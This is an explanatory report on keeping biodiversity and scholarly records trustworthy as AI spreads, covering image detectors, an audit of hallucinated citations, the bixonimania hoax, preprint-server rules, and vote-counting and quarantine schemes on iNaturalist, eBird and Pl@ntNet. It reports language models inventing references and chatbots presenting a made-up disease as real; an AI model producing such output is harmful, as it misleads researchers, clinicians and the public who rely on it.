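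This approach leaves about 60,000 generated images unchecked. Most would presumably show common species in ordinary places, but they could still matter in large numbers, or to anyone who trains a model on them.

The 48 percent figure also depends on an excellent detector. It falls to 28 percent with Gemini's measured rates, and to about 4 percent with the 3.8 percent hit rate from von Stryk and Keuper's test. If detectors make more mistakes on unusual but genuine pictures, as people do, the figure would be lower still.

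Even in the second row, automatically removing every flagged record would delete more real rarities than fakes. It would also treat some honest people much worse than others. If a detector reacts to the processing in one model of phone, it may flag the same birder's photographs again and again. Ten such flags would look like a pattern of cheating, even though they all had the same innocent cause.

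Detectors often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Yu and colleagues' test, 222 of the 600 AI images each got past at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors. A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that the image is generated. The *Frontier vision-language models* study found that the best models beat young adults on portraits but not on calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy.

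A low score also shouldn't end a review when the reviewer has other reasons to doubt the record. In the table's third row, the detector would miss 20 of the 200 generated pictures, and in practice it would probably miss a larger share of subtle edits.

Finally, a detector may correctly flag a photograph as altered by software without indicating whether the change matters. A reviewer has to find out whether the software smoothed the sky or added a stripe to the sparrow. The best way is to ask the photographer for the original file, and a high detector score is a good reason to ask.

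## Checking machine-written papers and reference lists

A reviewer who doubts a photograph can ask for the original file, but a paper has no equivalent. Software that tries to recognise machine-written prose has the same base-rate problem as an image detector. However, nearly every paper has a reference list, and a reviewer can check whether each listed work exists. When asked for sources, language models often cite articles that nobody wrote. These "hallucinated citations", as researchers call them, may include a plausible title, suitable authors and a real journal.

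Suppose a paper reports that a new drug lowered blood pressure in 200 patients, and cites a 2019 trial of a similar drug. Anyone can check in a minute or two whether the 2019 trial exists, without knowing any medicine. The new finding is much harder to check. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), a reviewer has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the methods suit the question and the evidence supports the conclusion. Every later reader who wants to be sure must repeat this work. Even a careful reading may not reveal that the patients were invented.

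The 2019 trial might also exist but have found something different from what it is cited for, which nobody will notice without reading it. This kind of error is probably more common than an invented reference, and no software reliably finds it yet.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the references of 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three are preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles, from which they took a 10 percent sample. They looked for each reference as follows:

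1. They searched for its title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work, and tolerated small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1 percent of references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54 percent.
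4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Some references that failed all four steps were still real, such as articles that the main databases don't index. The researchers therefore used the unmatched rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. For example, if 1 percent of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4 percent of the 2025 references were hallucinated. That would be about four of every 14 unmatched references, but the method can't identify which ones.

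The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025, the estimates were:

| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, so the problem extends beyond unreviewed preprints.

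Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, they rose with the estimated use of AI in writing. The correlation was only moderate (0.44), but together with the timing it makes AI the most likely cause by far.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. That second share rose more on SSRN, by 2 points. Removing the obviously bad papers would therefore leave much of the problem in papers that otherwise look sound.

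Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and an estimated 78.8 percent of the hallucinated citations got through moderation. The researchers then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, where 85.3 percent of the hallucinated citations remained. Journals may do slightly better than this suggests, since some unmatched references are real and should remain.

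The totals are probably too low, because the method counts only invented titles and ignores small errors. Step 4 also misses invented references that several papers have copied, because Google Scholar shows those papers citing them and the audit then counts them as real. This weakness will get worse. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, which appear only because other papers cite them.

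### Bixonimania

A reference can also pass an existence check when the paper it points to is nonsense. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

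*Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, has a lead author whose name means roughly "lying loser". It describes a trial on "made-up individuals" with funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. A dermatologist should also have noticed that its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that its patients have skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

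Chatbots were repeating the claim by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of the prompts named bixonimania, and others only described symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies and then, after ruling those out, bixonimania. The chatbots had probably found the claim by searching the web, not through training, because the April answers came so soon after the first posts.

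Then human authors repeated it. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. The paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the preprint. It isn't clear whether the authors got the reference from a chatbot or found it themselves, but they are very unlikely to have read the preprint closely.

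*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper on 10 April, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported the hoax. Futurism recounted that even in 2026, ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* was that the disease was probably made up, but a few days later its answer was that the disease was real.

By the end of 2024, a doctor who looked up bixonimania could have found blog posts, preprints, chatbot answers and a journal article. All of them went back to one team's joke, though they looked like separate sources. If one independent report multiplies the odds that a disease is real by five, three independent reports would multiply them by 125. But if two of the three only repeat the other, they would have appeared whether or not the disease existed, and the multiplier is still five. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal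 citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) warns that the longer text recirculates without records of where its claims came from, the harder it gets to separate independent evidence from repetition.

Checking the reference list in the *Cureus* article would not have helped, because the preprint it cited did exist, but checking the preprint's own list would have. Three of the preprint's nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before anyone had invented the word.

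### What preprint servers have done

arXiv doesn't peer-review papers. Its volunteer moderators check that each one is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media quoted arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles. The rule saves moderators a lot of work. It probably does less for accuracy, given how many hallucinated citations survive journal review.

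SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, required submitting authors to link an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers. It then stopped accepting new papers about AI for 90 days, except those that peer-reviewed journals had accepted and some empirical studies of AI in society.

The arXiv moderator Thomas Dietterich announced penalties on 14 May 2026 for authors who submit unchecked AI output, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. CERN Courier (2026) explains that they risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After that, some must have their work pass peer review before arXiv will accept it, typically three times. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but not people listed without their permission. When a collaboration has thousands of members,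 arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts about whether arXiv could do this at scale. The audit suggests the doubts are justified. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. If the audit's rise of 3.6 points still held, about 1,450 of those papers would have a few extra references that nobody could find. arXiv would need firm proof before each suspension, and it would be suspending many people for one careless line.

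Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions were nearly double the 20,569 received two years earlier and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so large teams can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers in October, about 4 percent more than in September. Growth over the previous two years had averaged nearly 3 percent a month, so the cap has not visibly slowed growth, though one month is too short to be sure.

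### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Ma argues that these rules respond to a change in the effort needed to write a paper. A plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which discouraged most people who had nothing to report. AI has removed much of that work without making papers much easier to check. At ten minutes per submission, arXiv needed about 3,400 hours of moderation in September 2024 and 6,700 in September 2026. It would have needed those hours even if every additional paper had been excellent.

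Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to solve the problem, even if it makes fewer mistakes and catches more of them. Careless authors can keep using worse systems, and so can paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which somebody still has to check. This argument about checking is weaker for reference lists, because one program can look up a million references with little effort. It is stronger for experiments, since no program can determine from the text alone whether the 200 patients in a study existed.

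Ma proposes that authors submit each paper with a "blueprint" that maps every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers can check one piece at a time. This would make honest papers easier to check. But an AI system could write a plausible blueprint for a false paper, so reviewers would still have to examine the evidence.

Servers could instead make submitting harder, but that would shut out honest newcomers too. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the last-listed authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had published 62 percent fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers. A rule that favoured experienced authors would therefore remove a larger share of the bad references, but it would also be very unfair. If 5 percent of beginners' papers contained an invented reference, refusing all beginners would turn away 19 papers without one for every paper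 that had one.

arXiv's rules are milder than that, but they still weigh more on people without connections. A student working alone has no co-authors to share the monthly limit with, and will find it harder than a professor to get three papers through peer review after a suspension. Reference checks are fairer because they test the paper, not the author's career, and a beginner can pass by correcting the list.

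### A check that a repository could run

A preprint server could adapt the audit's method to individual papers:

1. Look up each identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and compare the title it leads to with the title in the list.
2. If there is no identifier, search several catalogues for the title, then compare the authors and year.
3. Set aside websites, software and other sources that the catalogues don't cover.
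4. Send the remaining mismatches to the submitter, who can fix a typing error or supply a copy of the work. A moderator examines whatever the submitter can't resolve.
5. Record the result for each reference, with the date and the catalogue or person that confirmed it.

Comparing authors matters because invented titles often resemble real ones. The bixonimania preprint cites a 2022 review by B. Johnson and others whose title begins "Periorbital Hyperpigmentation: A Comprehensive Review". A loose title search could match it to a real 2016 review with almost the same title but different authors. The server should also ignore catalogue entries that exist only because other papers cite them, or a widely cited fake will pass the check because of those citations.

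arXiv papers in the audit had about 30 references each, so September 2026's submissions would contain about 1.2 million. If 1.54 percent failed to match, as after the audit's third step, the server would have about 18,700 mismatches, or roughly one for every two papers. At the August 2025 rate, only about 4,700 of them would be hallucinated. This is why the submitter should see them first. Someone who has read an obscure article can usually produce it in a few minutes, whereas a moderator might search for an hour. It is also why a mismatch should lead to a question and not directly to a suspension.

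The saved results remain useful after the paper is public because a cited work may later turn out to be false. "Matched by DOI" shows only that the work existed on the day of the check. When the bixonimania preprint was withdrawn, the staff of a server with these records could have listed every paper that cited it and asked each paper's authors whether their conclusions depended on it.

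## Human review and how to count agreement

A program can check a reference by looking it up, but there is nowhere to look up which beetle is in Ana's photograph. iNaturalist settles such questions by counting opinions. According to its *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record can become Research Grade if it has a date, coordinates and a photograph or sound, and the organism is wild. At least two people must also identify the organism, and more than two-thirds of those who do must agree on a species or something narrower. The observer can be one of the two, so on iNaturalist Tom's agreement would make Ana's ladybird Research Grade.

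If Ana and Tom are both wrong, a single expert who disagrees can remove the Research Grade label, because two votes against one are exactly two-thirds, which isn't enough. If neither of them changes their mind, it takes five correct votes to make the record Research Grade under the right name. It makes sense that a wrong agreement is easier to break than to replace. But the expert still has to find the record, and many identifiers spend their time on records labelled "Needs ID".

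Agreement is strong evidence when people judge separately. Suppose two people each get one name in ten wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong on about one record in 100, and even then they may choose different wrong names. When they agree, they will be right about 99 percent of the time. If the second person repeats the first person's answer, the record will still show two votes, but they will be right only 90 percent of the time.

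### When the first opinion comes from a model

In an example with invented figures, a model names the organisms in 10,000 photographs and gets 1,000 wrong. The observers accept every suggestion. A second person then either agrees without looking or checks the photograph. A check catches 95 percent of the errors and confirms every correct name.

| Second identifiers who check | Agreed records | Wrong | Share wrong |
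|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9,050 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten | 9,145 | 145 | 1.6% |
| Half | 9,525 | 525 | 5.5% |
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

If only one person in ten agrees without looking, the error rate nearly triples. If half do, they account for 500 of the 525 wrong records that get through. A third vote would not help if the third person also copied the name. The 95 percent figure is probably too high, since people often have trouble with the same species that a model misidentifies.

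People were copying each other's identifications long before they started copying those made by models. In the iNaturalist forum thread *"Seen Nearby" vision suggestions often lead to incorrect identifications*, a self-described amateur recalled that they were the first prolific user in their region, and that after a couple of thousand observations, other people automatically gave them the benefit of the doubt and their mistakes spread. The amateur saw the same thing happening with the platform's model. The thread also describes a wasp identifier who was right perhaps 50 to 60 percent of the time, but whom many users treated as an expert.

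### How often people follow wrong suggestions

Nobody seems to have measured how often iNaturalist users accept a wrong suggestion, but there are experiments on similar tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft themselves before seeing advice from an AI system. Members of the public switched to wrong advice 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Someone who sees the suggestion first has no earlier answer to defend, so the rate on a wildlife platform could be higher.

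Whether reviewers agree also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI. On iNaturalist, users can agree with a name in one click, but to disagree they have to find another name and perhaps defend it.

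There is also evidence that people who care about a task resist bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without overreliance used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Most people who identify organisms on iNaturalist are experienced and do it because they enjoy it, so they may be more like those experts. Beginners are a bigger worry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, cites earlier work in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when software disagreed.

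The study closest to wildlife recording is more encouraging. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, asked volunteers to identify British bumblebees with an interactive key, which narrows down the species as the user selects features such as stripes. A later version also showed the image-recognition model's three most likely species, with tips for telling them apart. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on an easy set of photographs and 12.5 points on a difficult one.

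When the right species was not among the model's three suggestions, people's accuracy still rose from 35 to 41 percent on the easy set and stayed at 59 percent on the difficult one. But this result rests on only 18 photographs, and the researchers replaced the old version with the new one instead of assigning people to them at random. Giving people three names to compare also encouraged them to think, so we shouldn't expect the same result from a platform that puts one name at the top of a menu.

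### Separate opinions in a museum

Sometimes a model is more useful if the people classifying the same data don't see its answer. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of classifications for 4,849 short sequences of camera-trap pictures: registered volunteers of MammalWeb, a British monitoring project; anonymous visitors to a Newcastle museum, who used touch screens; and an AI model. The people and the model worked separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards.

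| Source of the name | Correct |
|---|---|
| One anonymous visitor, on average | 55% |
| Most common answer from anonymous visitors | 71% |
| Model | 78% |
| One registered volunteer, on average | 94% |
| Most common answer from registered volunteers | 97% |
| Anonymous visitors' answer, where the model agreed | 98% |

Neither the visitors nor the model was very reliable alone, but they were right almost every time they agreed. When a child mistakes a badger for a fox, the software is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same picture. Some of the improvement comes from selection, since the visitors and the model agree more often on easy pictures. They agreed on only 1,713 sequences, 35 percent of the total.

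A separate answer from the model adds less when the person is already accurate. The first registered volunteer to look at a sequence was right 95 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the time when the model agreed. Checking for agreement would still save work, because the project could accept many of those sequences without waiting for more volunteers.

The study also shows that a vote count can mean little unless we know who voted. Six matching votes from registered volunteers made a name at least 95 percent likely to be right, while anonymous visitors needed 12 to reach the same level.

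### "Confirmed by Merlin"

eBird doesn't take votes. One of its reviewers decides whether to confirm an unusual report, and more of those reports now rest on Merlin Sound ID, the part of the Merlin app that names birds from their songs. Tim Carney, who reviews records in Maryland, told Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* that he used to email observers about up to 50 uncommon birds in a typical migration season, but that this work had grown dramatically. Marie Hosch, a reviewer in Florida, told the birding blog 10,000 Birds that people sometimes report "comically rare species" with only the comment "confirmed by Merlin". If there is a recording, listening to it usually shows that the app was wrong.

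Obvious mistakes are fairly harmless because reviewers notice them at once, as when Merlin has identified a South American jay in a Michigan backyard. Mistaken reports of the Philadelphia vireo are harder to catch. This uncommon North American migrant sounds very much like the common red-eyed vireo, and even experienced birders struggle to separate them by ear. The difference is partly in the rhythm of the song, but Merlin analyses only three seconds at a time. This also explains why it can mistake a mockingbird for the species the mockingbird is imitating.

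Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, reasonably argued to Audubon that birders have probably overlooked many Philadelphia vireos and that Merlin may be correcting that. Merlin also picks up high-pitched songs that people with hearing loss miss.

Both Carney and Weber could be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that of every 1,000 singing vireos in a county, 20 are Philadelphia vireos and 980 are red-eyed vireos. If Merlin correctly identifies 18 of the Philadelphia vireos but mislabels 2 percent of the red-eyed vireos as Philadelphia, it will produce 18 correct Philadelphia reports and about 20 false ones. A county where birders used to find only five Philadelphia vireos would have many more true records, but more than half of its new reports would be wrong. eBird could get real figures by having specialists listen to a few hundred recordings behind such reports.

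Several people using the same app are not independent witnesses. If Merlin identifies the same rare species for three birders under the same tree, a reviewer may take their three reports as confirmation, when they might all repeat one mistake. The reviewer should ask whether anybody saw the bird or recognised its song without the app.

The Cornell Lab asks people who rely on Merlin to upload the recording with their checklist. That may soon become easier. *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database* (Coleman, 2026) reported in July that Merlin's birdsong recordings would feed into eBird.

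### Thirty seconds per record

By March 2018, eBird's reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours examining almost 23 million observations, according to Kelling. That is about 30 seconds per observation. Hosch gave a similar account in 2025. She can accept most records in seconds, but a standard email takes a minute or two, and an odd call may require second opinions and a phone call to her co-reviewer.

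eBird doesn't seem to have published a newer total, but we can estimate one. The database grew from half a billion observations in March 2018 to 2 billion by January 2026, according to Birding Wire (2026). If reviewers still examined about 4.6 percent of them at 30 seconds each, the additional 1.5 billion required about 69 million reviews and 575,000 hours. In mid-2024, eBird had over 2,000 reviewers, compared with just over 1,300 in 2018. Spread across 2,000 people, the work comes to about 37 hours a year each.

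The workload is very uneven. Hosch gets a handful of reports a week in summer and more than five a day in winter. Review averages 30 seconds per record only because most records are easy. If one record in ten took five minutes, the average would rise to 57 seconds, and eBird would need almost twice as many volunteer hours.

Merlin's growth could have that effect. People saved 655,549 Merlin identifications during the 2025 Great Backyard Bird Count, an annual worldwide event, and 1,239,329 during the 2026 count, according to the event's *2025 Final Results* (2025) and *2026 Final Results* (2026). If all of the 2026 identifications became eBird reports and reviewers had to examine 5 percent, the event would add about 62,000 reviews. These would take around 520 hours at 30 seconds each, or over 2,000 hours if each one needed a two-minute email.

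### Weighted votes at Pl@ntNet

iNaturalist gives everybody's vote the same weight. Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app based in France, gives more weight to people who have correctly identified more species. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, describe the procedure:

1. Every user starts with a weight of 0.74.
2. For each plant, the system adds up the weights behind each proposed name and picks the heaviest.
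3. It accepts that name if the supporting weight is at least 2 and makes up at least 70 percent of the total.
4. It counts the species each user has named correctly, judging by the current names, and updates their weight. Species in a user's own observations count ten times as much as those they have named only for other people.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the results settle.

The formula for a user who has named *n* species correctly is:

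weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Someone with eight species has a weight just over 2 and can validate a record alone. Someone with 100 species has a weight of about 8.2.

Suppose three beginners give a plant the same wrong name and a botanist who has identified 100 species gives the right one. Under iNaturalist's rule, the beginners have three of the four votes, so the wrong name can become Research Grade. Pl@ntNet weights the votes, giving the beginners a combined weight of 2.2 and the botanist 79 percent of the total, so the right name wins.

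Lefort and colleagues tested the methods on 26,811 observations that known experts had named. Pl@ntNet's method matched the experts 99 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a two-thirds rule like iNaturalist's. The 60 percent figure makes the two-thirds rule look much worse than it is, because about 9,700 of those observations had only the expert's own vote, and the test counted a record as wrong if the rule hadn't accepted it yet. The rule could therefore score no more than 64 percent. The 1,263 observations on which people disagreed give a better comparison. Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90 percent of the experts' species in that group, simple majority voting 71 percent and the two-thirds rule 41 percent. Even this test favours a method that gives experts more weight, because it treats the experts' answers as the truth.

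AI makes one weakness of the weights more serious. The system treats a name as correct if it won the vote, so someone who accepts the model's suggestions can earn weight when other people accept them too. After doing this for eight species, that person can validate records alone.

Lefort and colleagues also considered giving the model a vote. When they treated it as an ordinary user, its weight grew until it overpowered the people, and the next model would have learned mostly from its predecessor's answers. They tried three alternatives:

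- The model gets a fixed weight of 1.7, too low to validate a record alone.
- The model can cast doubt on a name but cannot change it.
- The model votes only when its confidence is above a threshold.

The fixed weight isn't safe enough. A beginner who accepts the model's suggestion adds 0.74, which brings the total to 2.44 and validates the record, although the identification comes only from the model. The third option, with a threshold of 70 percent, did best in the tests. But the model was overconfident in its strongest predictions on plants that people disagreed about, and the researchers advise against using this option until they have corrected the confidence scores. Using the model only to cast doubt is the safest choice, because its mistakes then take up reviewers' time instead of adding false names.

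### Getting a real second opinion

A platform can keep votes independent by hiding the model's answer until a person has voted. It would also have to hide other people's identifications, since a voter can copy those just as easily. Hiding them completely would make records harder to find, because people usually search for the group they know. The platform could instead show that a record is a ladybird without showing which species others chose. It should store each person's first answer even if they change it later, because people sometimes abandon a correct answer when they see a wrong one. Beginners who can't identify anything without help could still use the model's suggestions, but their votes would not count as separate opinions.

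Requiring at least one vote from somebody who hadn't seen a suggestion or an earlier name would be better than giving less weight to votes that a model prompted, because iNaturalist can't reliably identify those votes. Its icon only records a click on the menu. The requirement would also stop many copied votes from counting as strong agreement.

Platforms can also ask identifiers for a reason. With Tom's note about brown legs and an M-shaped mark, other people know what to look for in the photograph. The reason should come from the person, not the model. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with a model's advice and explanation. They found that wrong explanations can mislead people, and warn that an explanation may be wrong even when the name is right. Writing a million reasons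 at 30 seconds each would take volunteers more than 8,000 hours, so a platform should ask for them only on difficult or important records.

Specialists can take the hardest cases. BeeWatch, the British bumblebee project that supplied Sharma and colleagues' photographs, automatically sends records to experts when volunteers don't agree enough. Kelling says eBird has planned to divide the work differently, with identification experts handling the birds and good communicators helping people fill in their checklists properly. But a rule like BeeWatch's, which is triggered by disagreement, will miss a wrong name that everybody has copied. Platforms should also send specialists some unanimous records, especially of species that the model is known to confuse.

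This needn't involve many records. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, where half of the second identifiers check, suppose that 1,000 photographs show easily confused species and account for 700 of the model's 1,000 errors. If the platform required a real check on those 1,000 photographs and changed nothing else, the number of wrong agreed records would fall from 525 to about 190, and their share of all agreed records from 5.5 to 2.1 percent.

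## Flagging, quarantining and restoring records

A specialist may need days or weeks to resolve a doubtful record, and in the meantime the platform has to decide who can see it. Deleting the record may lose a genuine sighting, but people will copy it if it stays up. The usual compromise is to quarantine the record, keeping it but withholding it from public display, analysis and export until somebody resolves it.

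A repository could manage this with five states:

| State | What it means | What the public sees | Who can move it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has questioned the record | Everything | Any established user, by flagging it |
| Flagged | Somebody has given a specific reason for doubt | The record with a warning | A curator |
| Quarantined | A curator thinks the doubt is serious | A short notice | A second curator, after hearing from the observer |
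| Confirmed artificial | Two curators agree that the evidence is false | A short notice | A senior curator, on appeal |
| Restored | The doubt was mistaken, or the observer has supplied sound evidence | Everything, including the history | Any established user with a new reason for doubt |

The observer should be able to see the record whatever its status, along with the reason for each change. eBird and iNaturalist each use parts of this scheme, but they differ in what they hide.

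### What eBird and iNaturalist hide

eBird has two tags for media that break its editing rules, and only curators and reviewers can apply them. "Over-edited" is for a real photograph or recording that somebody has processed too heavily. eBird leaves the file public and searchable, shows the tag with it, and encourages the contributor to upload a less edited version. "Artificial" is for media that AI wholly or largely generated, or that editing has changed so much that they no longer reliably show the bird. eBird removes these from checklists, searches and all its other public pages, so only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can see them.

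The tags apply to the media, not the sighting. Someone who saw a grasshopper sparrow and then spoiled the photograph still saw the sparrow. But if a reviewer accepted an unusual report because of its photograph, the report should go back to the reviewer once the photograph is tagged Artificial. eBird treats a rarity record supported by a generated picture as falsified, which handles the worst cases, but its policy doesn't cover the others.

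Reviewers at eBird mark flagged sightings Accepted or Unconfirmed, and only the observer can see the Unconfirmed ones. An accepted sighting can be questioned later, because whenever volunteers change a filter, eBird runs all the region's old records through it again. An observer may therefore get an email about a bird they reported years ago. Other people can still see some flagged reports before review. Massa notes that eBird sends out rare bird alerts before reviewers have assessed the sightings, and eBird lets researchers include unreviewed reports in their downloads on request.

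On iNaturalist, any user can flag a photograph or sound as "Artificially Generated Content". The site then replaces the file with a notice and lowers every observation that uses it to casual grade, the label for records that don't qualify as research data. If a real picture has been edited inaccurately, users vote against its accuracy instead. The picture stays up, but the record becomes casual if the community decides the picture is inaccurate. iNaturalist asks voters to explain their reasons and to withdraw their votes if the observer removes the picture. Some voters will have left the site by then, so it would be safer for the software to cancel the votes automatically.

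eBird would therefore hide the altered picture of the grasshopper sparrow and could keep the sighting, whereas iNaturalist would leave the picture up and drop the record from its research data. Both choices make some sense, because an eBird report can be valid without a photograph, but an iNaturalist record has little value without one.

### Fast flags and wrongful flags

iNaturalist's flag works faster than eBird's tags because nobody has to approve it. Whether that is an advantage depends on how many flags are right and how long the wrong ones last.

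Suppose users flag 100 pictures, 90 of them correctly, and a curator would take 14 days to get to each one. Hiding all 100 at once keeps the 90 false pictures out of sight for an extra 1,260 picture-days. If the curator restores the ten genuine pictures after 14 days, they are hidden for a total of 140 picture-days. But if nobody checks the flags and the photographers take six months to notice, the total is about 1,800. If hiding a real picture for a day is as bad as showing a false one for a day, hiding the pictures at once has then done more harm than good.

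A contributor could plausibly take six months to notice that one of their records has been downgraded. In the iNaturalist forum thread *"Evidence accurately depicts organism or scene" Data Quality Metric questions*, a user asked for a notification whenever one of their records fell to casual grade, so that they could defend it and "not discover it months later by chance". iNaturalist asks people who flag a picture to leave a polite comment if possible, but doesn't require one.

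Even careful users will sometimes flag genuine pictures, because they disagree about what counts as AI, as the participants in *AI edited vs AI generated images* did.

iNaturalist could afford to have a second person look at every flag. At five minutes each, the roughly 1,400 AI flags that the Irish Examiner reported would take about 117 hours, spread over all the time the flag has existed. The best arrangement is probably to hide the picture immediately, notify the observer automatically, and have a curator confirm or lift the flag within two weeks. This works only while most flags are right, so it would be a bad way to handle flags from a detector that scans the whole site.

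eBird doesn't yet let users flag artificial media directly. They can report suspicious files on a web form, and eBird plans to add a flag later. It already has a way to decide whom to trust with one. Anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report a photograph or recording as the wrong species, which sends it to the local reviewer. The same threshold would discourage people who make accounts to harass a rival. It would also exclude a museum ornithologist who rarely submits checklists, so eBird should keep the form as well.

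### Appeals and account penalties

A contributor who thinks eBird has tagged their media by mistake can request a re-evaluation through a separate form. On iNaturalist, they can comment on the flag or send the staff a ticket. Neither platform's guidance gives a deadline for an answer. The original file is the most useful thing to send, if the contributor has it.

eBird imposes no further penalty for a single bad file if the contributor corrects it after hearing from a curator. Several Artificial tags, or a refusal to fix the files, can lead eBird to make all of the account's checklists and media non-public. eBird can make this permanent, although the person can still use eBird for their own lists. Deliberate falsification can bring the same penalty without the earlier steps. iNaturalist usually warns people before it suspends them, but it may suspend first if somebody is clearly malicious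 or posts artificial content on a large scale.

Making a whole account non-public is reasonable when someone has invented sightings, because nobody can tell which of their other sightings are real. It is much too harsh for a birder with 3,000 honest checklists who keeps using a bad "enhance" button. Hiding only that person's photographs would solve the problem and keep the sightings public. The distinction matters because most offenders are probably careless. Tony Iwane of iNaturalist told the Irish Examiner that most cases were unlikely to be malicious.

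### Why platforms should keep rejected records

Deleting a rejected record is simpler than quarantining it, but then nobody can correct a wrong decision. Auditors also need the rejected records to estimate how many genuine sightings reviewers turn down.

Keeping the files also makes patterns easier to see. Strange feathers in one photograph could be an accident of lighting, but if six photographs from the same account have the same strange feathers, the photographer probably uses a tool that adds them, and a curator can write one email about all six. The platform can also recognise a known fake when somebody posts it again.

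A platform has to delete some material completely, such as a photograph that shows where a child lives. It can still keep the record's identifier, the date and the reason for the removal.

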